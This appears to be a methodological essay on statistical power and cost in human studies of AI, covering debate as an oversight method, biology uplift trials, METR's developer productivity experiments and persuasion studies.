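Debate's advantage in final accuracy over a consultant who is wrong half the time is similar across studies: 10 points in Michael and colleagues' experiment with human debaters, 10 in Khan and colleagues', 10 in the COVID-19 experiment and 9 in Carro and colleagues' basic comparison. *Human-LLM Deliberation as Interactive Proof* (2026) draws the same conclusion from the earlier studies, including one with AI judges. The main exception is the 2023 comparison with GPT-4 debaters. Debate therefore probably has a real advantage over this kind of consultancy, although the newest experiment is inconclusive on its own.

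None of these experiments compares debate with an adviser as reliable as a good model normally is. *Confirmation bias* reported in 2025 that there was no known published study in which human judges did better with an oversight method than with open consultancy from a modern frontier model. Its two studies found no overall advantage for simpler methods, but neither tested a full debate.

How much this gap matters depends on what oversight is for. Debate may offer nothing if the aim is to get the most correct answers from a model that is usually right, but average accuracy is the wrong measure if the aim is to catch a model that misleads people on a few important questions. In the COVID-19 experiment, judges were right 70.1% of the time after debate and 37.4% of the time with a consultant who was wrong, a gain of about 33 points. Their accuracy was about 14 points lower after debate than with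 a consultant who was right.

The required sample size also depends heavily on the measure. If the COVID-19 figures held for a consultant that was right 75% of the time, debate and consultancy would differ in overall accuracy by only about 2 points, and detecting that difference would take about 8,000 independent judgments per method. Detecting the 33-point gain on questions where the consultant is wrong would take about 35 per method. Researchers can keep the efficient design, in which the consultant is wrong half the time, if they publish accuracy separately for right and wrong consultants. Readers can then weight the two figures by how often they expect a real adviser to be wrong.

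## Trials of whether language models help people do difficult tasks

A debate session in the COVID-19 experiment took about 11 minutes, so researchers could run hundreds of them. In uplift trials, people attempt much longer tasks with or without a model, and researchers compare how well they do. AI developers use the results to decide how strict a model's safeguards should be. *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks* (Zhang, Knight and colleagues, 2026) reports that Anthropic's trials found notable uplift on tasks related to acquiring biological weapons, which contributed to its decision to put Claude Opus 4 under stricter safeguards. If a trial missed such an effect, a company could release a dangerous model without those safeguards.

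Zhang and colleagues add that earlier uplift studies had only about 8 to 10 participants. A trial that splits ten people into two equal groups has 80% power only if the true difference is at least about two standard deviations. Larger trials are hard to run because the tasks take weeks, few suitable people can spare the time, and hardly anyone succeeds at them. For *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology*, Hong, Kleinman and colleagues (2026) needed people with almost no laboratory experience who were free for eight weeks. They had to provide nearly 24,000 participant-hours of laboratory time, enough for 153 people to each attend 39 four-hour sessions.

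### Two disputed null results from 2024

In the best-known early studies, participants gave written answers. In *The Operational Risks of AI in Large-Scale Biological Attacks* (2024), Mouton, Lucas and Guest of the research organization RAND had small teams write attack plans, some with a language model and some with only the internet. Experts rated how viable the plans were, and the ratings did not differ significantly between the two groups. About a dozen teams took part. Even with 12 teams divided equally, a study has 80% power only to detect a difference of about 1.8 standard deviations or more.

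OpenAI's study *Building an Early Warning System for LLM-aided Biological Threat Creation* (Patwardhan and colleagues, 2024) included 50 biology experts and 50 students, and half of each group could use GPT-4. Those with GPT-4 scored higher on accuracy, by 0.88 points out of 10 among the experts and 0.25 among the students, but neither difference was significant after a correction for multiple comparisons. OpenAI concluded that GPT-4 provided at most a mild uplift. The cognitive scientist Gary Marcus objected that the correction had hidden a worrying effect among the experts.

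Both readings go beyond the data. With about 25 experts per group, the study had 80% power only for a difference of about 0.8 standard deviations, and the correction reduced its power further, so "at most mild" was too confident. But picking out the one comparison that passes an uncorrected test is likely to overstate the effect. GPT-4 is also far behind current models, so we can't infer much about the risk today from either reading.

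### The Active Site trial

Hong and colleagues, most of them at the research organization Active Site, tested whether language models help novices do hands-on laboratory work. They randomly assigned 76 novices to use only the internet and 77 to also use the leading models from Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI, without the classifiers that normally block dangerous requests. From June to August 2025, the novices worked alone on five laboratory tasks, which were harmless stand-ins for work that could be misused. The preregistered main outcome was whether a novice completed a core sequence of three tasks. The staff who assessed the results did not know who had used a model.

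Four people with models (5.2%) and five people without them (6.6%) completed the sequence. The risk ratio was 0.79, with a 95% interval from 0.24 to 2.62, so the data are compatible with models doing anything from cutting the completion rate by about three quarters to multiplying it by 2.6.

The researchers expected 18.8% of people to complete the sequence without models and 40.4% with them, based on simulations of the separate tasks. They calculated that 75 people per group would give 90% power in a one-sided test, which looks only for a benefit. The table compares the expected rates with the results. The observed rates for the second and third tasks are calculated from the published differences and ratios.

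| | Expected, internet only | Expected, with models | Observed, internet only | Observed, with models |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First core task (cell culture) | 53% | 58% | 55.3% | 68.8% |
| Second core task | 58.5% | 85.5% | 18.4% | 15.6% |
| Third core task | 42% | 63% | 11.8% | 18.2% |
| All three | 18.8% | 40.4% | 6.6% | 5.2% |

The expected completion rate for the first task was about right, but the rates for the other two were less than a third of what was expected. Outside forecasters, including biology experts, were also too optimistic, though less so. They predicted completion rates of 12% and 27%, which would have given the trial about 76% power. Hong and colleagues suggest that future trials may need larger pilots to estimate success rates. If nobody succeeds in a pilot of 20 people, the true success rate could still be as high as about 14%.

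### Why rare success reduces power

When success is rare, the precision of a risk ratio depends almost entirely on the number of successes. The standard error of its natural logarithm is:

standard error = √(1/a − 1/n₁ + 1/b − 1/n₂)

The standard error of the log risk ratio is √(1/a − 1/n₁ + 1/b − 1/n₂), where a and b are the numbers of successes in the two groups and n₁ and n₂ are the numbers of people. With four successes among 77 people and five among 76, the standard error is 0.65, so a rough 95% interval for the risk ratio runs from the estimate divided by 3.6 to the estimate multiplied by 3.6. The interval would have been no narrower if the groups had been ten times as large but produced the same nine successes.

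The planned completion rates would have produced about 45 successes. Only five people in the internet group completed the sequence, so at least 13 people with models would have had to complete it for the result to be significant, 2.6 times the rate without models. An observed doubling would have counted as a null result. Hong and colleagues calculate that their trial had about 36% power to detect a doubling of the odds and 73% power to detect a tripling.

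The next table gives the sample needed to detect a doubling with 80% power in an ordinary two-sided test.

| Success rate without a model | Rate if it doubles | People per group | Expected successes in both groups |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20% | 40% | 82 | 49 |
| 10% | 20% | 199 | 60 |
| 6.6% | 13.2% | about 320 | 63 |
| 2% | 4% | 1,141 | 68 |
| 1% | 2% | 2,319 | 70 |

The required number of people rises almost thirtyfold from the top row to the bottom, while the number of successes changes much less. At the success rate seen in the Active Site trial, detecting a doubling would take about 640 people, or 320 per group, and 100,000 hours of laboratory time. A one-sided test, like the one Hong and colleagues used, would reduce the sample to about 250 per group. With a two-sided test, raising the power to 95%, which *Evaluating Human-AI Safety* recommends for dangerous uplift, would increase the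 sample to about 530 per group.

Making the tasks easier would produce more successes, but models may help with easy tasks and not with the hard ones that matter for safety. Giving people more time is better if real attackers would also have more time.

### What the other analyses add

Because so few people finished, Hong and colleagues looked for other evidence in their data. They registered some of these analyses before they knew who was in which group, and added others afterwards.

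| Analysis | Status | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Success on each task | Planned | Higher with models on four of five tasks, but no difference was significant |
| Late milestones on four tasks | Planned | Higher with models on three tasks and almost equal on the other, with no significant difference |
| Time to success | Planned as exploratory | About six days faster on the cell culture task (p = 0.02), with no significant difference on the core sequence or the other tasks |
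| Combined estimate from all tasks | Post hoc | Success on a typical task 1.42 times as likely (95% interval 0.74 to 2.62) |
| Progress through intermediate steps | Exploratory | 81% to 96% probability that models helped, depending on the task |

The cell culture result is the strongest for any single task. In the full sample, 68.8% of people with models succeeded, compared with 55.3% of those without (p = 0.059). Among the 128 people who attended nearly all sessions, the difference was significant (79.7% compared with 62.5%, p = 0.025). But these p values are one-sided, and the researchers did not correct them for testing several tasks; with a correction, the second difference would not be significant either.

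The combined estimate comes from a Bayesian model that uses successes on all five tasks and allows for differences between tasks and between people. Using all the tasks makes sense because the trial produced far more successes on single tasks than completed sequences. The estimate of 1.42 is a prediction for a typical task of this kind. For the core sequence, the model gives 1.32, with an interval from 0.69 to 2.35. The upper limit for the typical task, 2.62, happens to be the same as the upper limit in the original analysis of the core sequence.

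The two estimates measure different things. If a project needed three independent steps and a model made each 1.42 times as likely to succeed, the whole project would be about 2.9 times as likely to succeed. The estimate for the core sequence suggests no such compounding, but is too imprecise to rule compounding out.

The intermediate steps show a more consistent pattern, with the group that had models ahead at 21 of 22 steps. This is weaker evidence than 21 successes in 22 separate experiments, because the same people attempted every task and anyone who reached a late step had already passed the earlier ones. The exception was final success on the second core task, where people with models started sooner but often received incorrect advice. Models may therefore help novices begin a difficult project without helping them finish it.

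The researchers also asked whether people who used the models more did better on the cell culture task. They found no significant relationship and argued that this counts against a simple link between use and success. But the odds ratio for success was 1.39 per standard deviation of extra use, with an interval from 0.71 to 2.73, so this result is inconclusive too. People chose how much to use the models, and those who struggled may have used them more, which could hide a real benefit.

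### "No substantial uplift" or "inconclusive"?

Hong and colleagues conclude that the models "did not substantially increase novice completion of complex laboratory procedures" but brought a modest benefit. They acknowledge that the trial was underpowered. Whether the data support "not substantially" depends on how we measure the effect.

The trial is fairly informative when the effect is measured in percentage points. The interval for the difference in completion rates runs from −9.9 to +6.9 points, which excludes the 21.6-point gain the researchers planned for. This is good evidence against the view that the models of that time could turn a large share of novices into competent laboratory workers within eight weeks.

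As a ratio, the same result is inconclusive because it doesn't rule out a doubling of the success rate. If 1,000 people attempted something like the core sequence and 66 would succeed without help, a doubling would add 66 successes. That is a gain of 6.6 percentage points, which is just inside the interval. For a task where one success could cause a catastrophe, the ratio matters more than the percentage of novices who become competent.

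The combined estimate reduces the uncertainty but doesn't remove it. A rough calculation from the published intervals gives about a 13% probability that language models at least double success on a typical task, and about 7% for the core sequence. These probabilities depend on the statistical model and its prior. A company that would add safeguards at even a 5% chance of a doubling should still add them, while one that required a chance above 20% could reasonably wait. "No sign of a large uplift, but a doubling remains possible" would be a fairer summary than "no uplift" or "no information".

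Even a precise null result from a larger version of the trial would have applied to novices like its participants, not to people who are good at getting help from a model. Participants had only four hours of training in using models, and 40% of those with access never uploaded an image for a model to examine. People in both groups named YouTube as their most helpful resource.

### A clear effect on computer-based tasks

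Zhang and colleagues used models from the same period, including OpenAI's o3, Gemini 2.5 Pro and Claude Opus 4, but their novices answered questions and wrote code instead of working in a laboratory. With models, accuracy rose from about 5% to over 17%. The odds ratio was 4.16, with an interval from 2.63 to 6.87. (The paper describes this as being 4.16 times more accurate, but that is the ratio of the odds. Accuracy itself rose about 3.5-fold.)

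This effect was easier to detect because it was larger and each attempt took hours instead of weeks. Detecting a rise from 5% to 17% takes about 106 independent answers per condition. Ten people without a science degree worked through most of the 206 written questions over two months, alternating between having a model and only the internet. Another 47 people with technical backgrounds typically did one coding task each.

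The first group was small, which limits how far the result generalizes. The researchers also alternated the conditions in a fixed order instead of randomizing them. Neither problem is likely to explain a difference this large, particularly since novices with models did better on seven of the eight sets of tasks.

On the remaining set, a long virology exercise, people without models scored 58.2% and people with models scored 53.4%. Zhang and colleagues suggest that models made no difference because everyone had received the key scientific paper. But only 15 people did this exercise, which may have been too few to detect an effect. If about half had a model, the comparison had 80% power only for a difference of about 1.5 standard deviations or more.

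The two trials are compatible. If models had multiplied the odds of completing the core sequence by 4.16, the completion rate would have risen from 6.6% to about 23%, an increase that the Active Site interval excludes. Models from mid-2025 therefore helped novices much more with answering questions than with completing that sequence. This is a reason not to estimate physical uplift from written tests, although the laboratory trial can't show how much smaller the physical uplift was.

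### Selection bias in METR's developer studies

The Active Site trial was imprecise because too few participants succeeded, but it showed little sign of bias. Twelve people in the internet group and 13 in the model group left early or missed too many sessions, and the main analysis counted them as failures. A study of software developers by METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI systems, had plenty of data but a biased selection of people and tasks.

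METR's original experiment ran from February to June 2025. Experienced developers listed tasks from their own open-source projects, and METR randomly decided for each task whether they could use AI. Tasks took 19% longer with AI, with an interval from 2% to 39% longer. *We are Changing our Developer Productivity Experiment Design* (Becker, Rush and colleagues, 2026) describes a follow-up that began in August 2025, with 57 developers and more than 800 tasks. According to METR (2026), AI reduced the time per task by 18% for the ten developers who had taken part before, with an interval from 38% less to 9% more. For the 47 new developers, the reduction was 4%, with an interval from 15% less to 9% more.

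Neither reduction is statistically significant, but METR considers the data unreliable for other reasons. More developers refused to take part because they did not want to do half of their work without AI. Among those who took part, 30% to 50% said they had held back some tasks for the same reason. One developer finished none of the tasks METR had assigned to be done without AI. The lower pay, $50 an hour instead of $150, probably made developers less willing to work without AI. Some developers also ran several AI agents at once, which made it hard to record the time spent on each task.

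A larger sample can't correct for tasks that developers never submit. Suppose, with invented numbers, that AI saves 40% of the time on half of all tasks and nothing on the rest, so the average saving is 20%. If developers hold back half of the tasks where AI helps, such tasks make up a third of the submissions, and the average saving in the study is about 13%. With 800 tasks, the confidence interval might run from 3% to 23%, which includes the true figure. With 8,000, it would run from about 10% to 16%, which is much more precise but excludes the true figure.

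A reanalysis supports METR's view that its experiment understated the benefit of AI because developers held back some tasks. TFD (2026), in *Assessing heterogeneity in METR's late 2025 developer productivity experiment*, estimated a speed-up of 6% across all tasks and 12% for tasks that developers had predicted would be much quicker with AI, which are the ones they were most likely to hold back. The reanalysis can't measure the speed-up on the missing tasks, because they may differ from similar tasks that developers did submit.

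Surveys avoid this problem because respondents don't have to give up AI, but they may misjudge how much it helps. METR surveyed 349 technical workers, whose median estimates were that AI had made their work 1.4 to 2 times as valuable, but METR doubts that the effect is so large. The survey asked about value and speed separately because finishing a task faster is not the same as producing more that an employer wants (METR, 2026). METR's *Updated Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section* criticizes Anthropic for relying, in a safety assessment, on a survey about model use. Besides the small sample, it lists the wording of the questions and the difficulty of getting accurate answers as weaknesses, and a larger sample would not fix those two.

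Better designs can reduce selection bias. METR has considered shorter experiments with higher pay, which would make developers more willing to work without AI. It has also considered assigning each developer to use AI on all tasks or none. Developers could not then hold back particular tasks, but more of them might refuse to take part, and the study would lose the precision of a paired design.

In November 2026, METR tried another solution in a pilot described in *Measuring AI Uplift on a Fixed Research Task* (2026). Participants all had eight hours to speed up the same model-training program, so they could not choose an easier task. They used one of two Anthropic models, Claude Opus 4.6 or the newer Fable 5, so nobody had to work without AI. People with Fable 5 needed about 4.4 hours to match what people with Opus 4.6 achieved in eight, a speed-up of 1.8 times.

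This design measures one model's advantage over another, not the benefit of having AI at all. It also uses a single task, so adding participants would make the estimate for that task more precise but would not show whether Fable 5 has a similar advantage on other research tasks. To find out, METR would need to repeat the experiment with a variety of tasks, even if fewer people did each one.

### Why null results need a date

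An uplift trial measures the effect of particular models on particular users. Its confidence interval still applies to those models after a better one appears, but it sets no upper limit on the new model's effect. The Active Site trial ended on August 22, 2025, and its participants had GPT-5 for only the last two weeks. Developers had released newer models by the time Hong and colleagues published the results in February 2026. People also get better at using models, so the same model might help novices more a year later.

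The developers who returned for METR's follow-up went from a slowdown with AI in the original experiment to an apparent speed-up less than a year later. The speed-up was not significant by itself, but the change between the experiments was. A rough calculation from the published intervals, treating the two estimates as independent, gives p = 0.02. Selection bias probably made the change look smaller than it was. By the time of the follow-up, the 2025 slowdown had probably become a speed-up, and a reader who took the nonsignificant result to mean that AI has no effect on developers would have missed this change.

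Evidence that a model helps people is more likely to apply to later models than a null result is. If novices could do something dangerous with a model from 2025, they can probably do it with a more capable model too, unless its developer has added effective safeguards. A null result may not hold for a newer model, because that model may solve the problem that stopped people before. In the Active Site trial, for example, models often gave incorrect advice on the second core task. A model that gave correct advice on that task could raise the completion rate sharply, even if it were only slightly better at everything else.

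Researchers should name the models in the conclusion, as in "novices with the leading models of June to August 2025", and report how much training the users had. They can also say in advance which improvements would make a new trial necessary, such as a model reliably solving the steps where participants got stuck. Testing each new model on those steps takes hours, while a trial takes weeks. This check can show when an old null result no longer applies, but not that a model is safe.

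## What academic groups and AI laboratories can afford to find out

The cost of a trial affects how often researchers can repeat it for new models. In Study 1 of *Confirmation bias*, 192 people answered difficult questions with a model's help. The researchers paid each person £18.16, or about £3,500 in total before the recruitment platform's fees. Everyone answered four questions, so one answer cost £4.54. The table applies that price to sample sizes calculated as in earlier sections, with 80% power and independent answers.

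| What the study must show | Answers needed | Cost |
|---|---|---|
| Debate's 33-point advantage over an adviser who is wrong | 70 | £320 |
| A difference between 70% and 80% | 588 | £2,700 |
| A difference between 70% and 75% | 2,502 | £11,400 |
| A difference between 70% and 72% | about 16,200 | £73,000 |
| Two equal methods differ by less than 5 points | about 3,400 | £15,500 |
| Two equal methods differ by less than 2 points | about 21,400 | £97,000 |

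If each person used only one method and their four answers had a correlation of 0.1, every cost would rise by 30%. At these prices, £5,000 is enough to detect a difference of about 7.5 points from a baseline of 70%, and £50,000 is enough to detect a difference of about 2.4 points.

Experts cost much more than ordinary online participants. *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues, 2026) compares how well people and AI models change opinions in written conversations. It reports that ordinary online participants earned £12 an hour, elite competitive debaters £30 and professional canvassers £140. The next table shows what other studies would cost at those rates.

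| Study | Hours | At £12 | At £30 | At £140 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2,800 debate sessions of 11 minutes | 513 | £6,200 | £15,400 | £72,000 |
| A five-hour task, to detect 0.5 standard deviations (128 people) | 640 | £7,700 | £19,200 | £90,000 |
| A five-hour task, to detect 0.2 standard deviations (786 people) | 3,930 | £47,000 | £118,000 | £550,000 |

Paying people for their time on the task may be the smaller part of the cost. The 56 debaters each spent about eight paid hours researching the issues, which comes to £13,400. Their 1,030 conversations, at the median length of 14 minutes, come to about £7,200, and performance bonuses added about £8,900.

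Laboratory trials cost far more. At £12 an hour, the 24,000 participant-hours of the Active Site trial would cost about £286,000. The 100,000 hours needed to detect a doubling of the success rate would cost £1.2 million, excluding staff, equipment and materials.

### Access to models

More money for participants doesn't help researchers who can't get the right model. In *The levers of political persuasion with conversational AI* (2025), Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues measured how far 19 models could shift people's political opinions and whether larger models were more persuasive. They could give open models the same final training, and among these a tenfold increase in computation raised the effect by 1.83 percentage points (interval 1.42 to 2.25). Among models whose developers had done the final training, the estimate was 0.32 points (interval −1.18 to 1.85).

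Most of the models in that second comparison were closed. Their developers had trained them in different and undisclosed ways, and the researchers had to rely on outside estimates of their scale. Two versions of GPT-4o, apparently of equal scale, differed by 3.5 points. Recruiting more people would not have separated the effects of scale and training.

Some outside groups get special access to models, but only if the developer agrees. In the Active Site trial, for example, novices used leading models without the usual safety classifiers.

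Computing power matters when an experiment requires training a model, for example to make it a better debater. Besiroglu, Bergerson and colleagues (2024) found in *The Compute Divide in Machine Learning* that academic laboratories produced about 65% of the most compute-intensive notable models in the early 2010s and about 10% in the early 2020s. For *$100K or 100 Days*, Khandelwal, Yun and colleagues (2024) surveyed 50 academic researchers. Respondents typically had one to eight graphics processors for days at a time, and 85% had no budget to rent more. The survey recruited by word of mouth and online, so its percentages are rough, and both papers' figures predate today's models.

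A group with little computing power can still train small models, but the results may not carry over to large ones. In the 2025 persuasion study, a small open model became at least as persuasive as an older version of GPT-4o when a second model chose each of its replies by predicted persuasiveness. This method added 2.32 points across the open models but only 0.63 across models with their developers' own training, so anyone who had tested only the open models would have overestimated the benefit for the others almost fourfold.

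### Access to users

Developers can also compare versions of a model among its existing users. Besiroglu and colleagues expect companies to focus on how a system behaves at scale with real users, which outsiders can rarely observe.

AI laboratories can study far more people than academic groups can. In an earlier example, a new chatbot raised the rate of serious harm from one user in 10,000 to two in 10,000, and a study needed about 470,000 people to detect the increase. That is less than half a percent of the users of a service with 100 million. A university would have to pay about £1.4 million to give 470,000 people a 15-minute session each at £12 an hour, and the harm might take months of use to appear.

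Developers can also use live traffic to answer questions that paid studies can't. In the 2026 persuasion study, people talked to the AI for about 14 minutes, and Hackenburg and colleagues acknowledge that conversations like these would be hard to reproduce outside a paid survey. Their experiment measures how such a conversation affects people, but a developer's usage records could show how many people have one without being paid to.

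Public voting sites such as Chatbot Arena give outsiders access to some real users. They record which answer a visitor prefers, but that preference doesn't show whether the visitor later acted on bad advice.

### What researchers report about their own limits

If money and access limited universities much more than companies, the difference might appear in their papers. *What Limits Us?* (Thaeprasit, Kehasukcharoen and colleagues, 2026) used a language model to classify the statements in 16,067 Limitations sections from papers at two leading language technology conferences between 2020 and 2025, and compared papers written entirely by large companies with papers that had no large-company authors.

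| Limitation reported | Large companies only | No large company | Difference in points (95% interval) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Restricted scope | 56.6% | 63.6% | −7.0 (−10.9 to −3.0) |
| Heavy computing requirements | 19.3% | 19.7% | −0.3 (−3.5 to +2.8) |
| Financial cost | 7.2% | 6.2% | +1.0 (−1.1 to +3.0) |
| Dependence on human labour | 5.1% | 5.5% | −0.4 (−2.1 to +1.4) |
| Barriers to accessing resources | 2.8% | 3.9% | −1.1 (−2.4 to +0.2) |

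The intervals are calculated from the published percentages, and the sample sizes, about 640 company papers and 11,000 others, are inferred from the intervals published with those percentages. Only the difference in scope was significant after correction for testing 40 categories. The other four intervals exclude gaps of more than about 3.5 percentage points, so the null result is fairly informative for computing requirements, which about a fifth of papers mention. It is less informative for access barriers, because the odds that a company paper mentions them could be anywhere from less than half the odds for other papers to slightly higher.

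Even a precise null result here would be weak evidence about AI laboratories. The researchers took their list of large companies from the Forbes Global 2000, which ranks publicly traded firms. OpenAI and Anthropic were private, so their papers count as having no large company involved. Authors also describe the limits of the study they ran, so a group that couldn't afford a human evaluation and ran an automatic one may never mention the human evaluation.

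A finer breakdown gives better evidence of an access gap. The share of papers that restricted their experiments to certain model sizes or families rose from 11.0% in 2022 to 17.5% in 2025. Authors often said they lacked the computing power for larger models or had left out closed ones.

Few authors seem to worry about sample size. Only 6.0% of papers fell into the category that includes evaluations too small for robust conclusions, even though it also covers missing baselines and several other faults. In trials of manual therapy, by contrast, sample size was among the limitations that authors acknowledged most often, according to a review that Thaeprasit and colleagues cite.

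### Do laboratories run more powerful studies?

The published studies don't show a simple split in which laboratories have statistical power and universities lack it. Hong and colleagues describe earlier hands-on biology studies, including Anthropic's, as rare, and as pilots that had ten or fewer participants, were short, or both. OpenAI's 2024 study of biological threats had 100 participants, and Google DeepMind's manipulation studies had more than 10,000.

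The 2025 persuasion study was larger still, with 76,977 responses from 42,357 people, and no AI company is listed among its funders. The UK's science department and the Leverhulme Trust, a charity, funded it, and the researchers used a publicly funded supercomputer. In *How do AI models persuade?*, the UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body, describes the study as its own work with several universities. Paying participants £12 an hour for the time they spent in the study's 91,000 persuasive conversations would cost about £164,000.

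That scale made very small effects detectable. Giving the models personal information about the participants made them 0.43 points more persuasive, with an interval from 0.22 to 0.64, which implies a minimum detectable effect of about 0.3 points. With a hundredth of the data, the minimum detectable effect would have been about 3 points, and the study would probably have reported no significant effect of personalization. The study also found that a conversation with an AI was 2.9 to 3.6 points more persuasive than a written message from one. Hackenburg and colleagues note that this finding contrasts sharply with the results of recent smaller studies.

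The length of the task seems to predict a study's size better than who runs it. Anyone with a moderate budget can recruit thousands of people for a ten-minute task, but recruiting people for eight weeks of laboratory work is difficult even for a rich company.

Large studies also produce inconclusive results. The researchers in the 2026 persuasion study did no power calculation. They recruited as many people as the participant pool, schedule and budget allowed, aiming for about 1,000 conversations with each group of human persuaders. When they slowed the AI down and shortened its messages to match the debaters', its advantage over coached debaters was 0.0 points, with an interval from −1.7 to +1.6. This null result is informative because the interval excludes the 4.1-point advantage that the unrestricted AI had. Coaching improved the debaters' results by 1.0 point, with an interval from −0.5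 to +2.5. That interval excludes a gain large enough to close the original 6-point gap with the AI, but leaves open whether coaching helps at all.

Laboratories also have the advantage of deciding what to publish. Besiroglu and colleagues argue that companies may hold back work on their models' risks because it could reveal trade secrets or harm their reputation. Their evidence on openness concerns code. In a sample of 94 papers that presented new models, 81% of all-academic teams released their code, and their regression implies about 49% for all-industry teams. The difference is significant, but the calculated interval for the industry figure runs from about 19% to 80%, so the difference could be very large or negligible. Withheld null results are harder to count than withheld code, and nobody outside a company can say how many it has withheld.

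### What a small study can establish

Small studies can detect large effects, such as the 33-point advantage in the first table. They can also refute strong claims. Suppose a developer says that at least 90% of users notice when its model gives dangerous advice. If 15 or fewer of 20 people notice, the claim fails a one-sided test at the 5% level. If the true rate is 60%, a study with 20 people will refute the claim 95% of the time. One reproducible counterexample is enough to refute a claim that something never happens, though 20 people without a failure would be very weak evidence for it.

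Small studies can sometimes detect mechanisms as well, when these involve large differences in what a model does. In the 2026 persuasion study, the unrestricted AI made about 37 factual claims per conversation and the restricted AI about 12. A few dozen transcripts would probably be enough to show this difference. It took more than 1,000 conversations with the restricted AI alone to show that the restriction reduced the change in people's opinions by about 4 points.

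Given the costs above, most small groups cannot afford to detect small differences or establish equivalence. They also cannot afford to rank similar systems. Suppose each of ten chatbots wins 52% of votes against the one ranked just below it. Testing the nine neighbouring pairs takes about 44,000 judgments, or £17,600 if a judgment takes two minutes at £12 an hour. Each test would still have a one-in-five chance of missing the difference. A leaderboard based on a few hundred judgments per system can separate the best from the worst, but the order of the systems in the middle is mostly due to chance.

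### Should researchers run underpowered studies at all?

Medical researchers have argued for decades about whether to run underpowered trials. Critics say these trials expose people to risk and inconvenience with little prospect of a useful answer, though many make exceptions for rare diseases, where no large trial is possible. Defenders reply that an imprecise estimate is better than none, and that several small trials can be combined later.

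Most evaluations of language models carry little risk for participants, so the main danger is that someone misreads the result. A null result from ten people, for example, could help a company justify releasing a dangerous model. The strongest argument for small studies is that their results can be combined. In the earlier example of ten teams that each ask 100 people about a chatbot that 55% prefer, most teams will find nothing significant, but their combined 1,000 answers have about an 89% chance of a significant result. But if only the significant results are published, combining them will still exaggerate the preference, and the literature would have been better off without those studies.

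The value of running a small study therefore depends largely on whether its data will be available regardless of the result. Some kinds of participants are also too rare to recruit in large numbers on any budget. The 56 debaters in the 2026 persuasion study had all reached at least the semifinals of a major international competition. Few people have done that, and as with patients who have a rare disease, researchers who refused to study 56 of them because 500 would be better would learn nothing about them. A company that relies on a small study to show that a model is safe has a weaker excuse, because it can delay the release until it has better data.

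### Remedies and the evidence for them

Pooling studies helps only if they are similar enough to combine and the added ones are large enough to add much precision. In the newest debate experiment, debate's advantage over consultancy had an interval from −6 to +24 points. Combining it with the COVID-19 experiment gives an advantage of about 10 points, with a calculated interval from 4 to 16. This is almost the same as the result from the COVID-19 experiment alone, which had far more sessions. Several groups could gain much more by agreeing on one protocol and each collecting a similar share of the data, although differences between sites would add some uncertainty.

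Registered reports address selective publication, but they don't make samples larger. Before anyone knows the result, a journal reviews the plan of a study and agrees to publish the study. In psychology, registered reports support their hypotheses much less often than ordinary articles do, as we would expect if the format leads journals to publish more null results. Researchers may also choose the format for riskier hypotheses, so this comparison doesn't isolate the format's effect.

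Conferences can change what authors report, at least in form, by requiring it. Fewer than 10% of the papers that Thaeprasit and colleagues examined had a Limitations section when it was optional. The share rose to 97.8% at the first conference to require one, in 2022, and to 100% by late 2025. A rule that authors must state the number of raters and publish individual ratings might work as quickly, because anyone can check whether they have complied. But authors can include a required section without reporting anything useful in it. In 2025, the classifier found no stated limitation in the Limitations sections of 90 papers, though in some of these, gaps appeared only as ideas for future work.

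Researchers have already used shared data to correct conclusions about AI oversight. *Confirmation bias* reanalyzes an earlier, more optimistic experiment, which was possible only because the original data were available. Transcripts are harder to share than ratings. In 2026, Hackenburg and colleagues published the data behind all their results but only 24 example conversations, because transcripts often contain personal data and could help someone train a more persuasive model. Other researchers can still recalculate every interval, which is enough to judge power.

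Public funding has the clearest record, since it paid for the largest study described here, the 2025 persuasion study, which used a supercomputer from the UK's national programme. Besiroglu and colleagues had recommended publicly funded computing for research that companies neglect, and named that programme as an example. One success doesn't show that such programmes work in general. Funders that want well-powered human evaluations also have to budget for participants' pay, which a grant of computing time doesn't cover.

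Laboratories could help at little cost by giving outside researchers access to unreleased models and by publishing their own ratings and null results. Besiroglu and colleagues call such controlled access "structured access" and propose independent audits as well. The Active Site trial shows that outsiders with suitable access can run a larger laboratory trial than any developer has published. But if developers grant access voluntarily, they can choose which questions outsiders study and may favour those least likely to embarrass them. An independent body that allocates access, or a legal duty to provide it, would reduce that risk.
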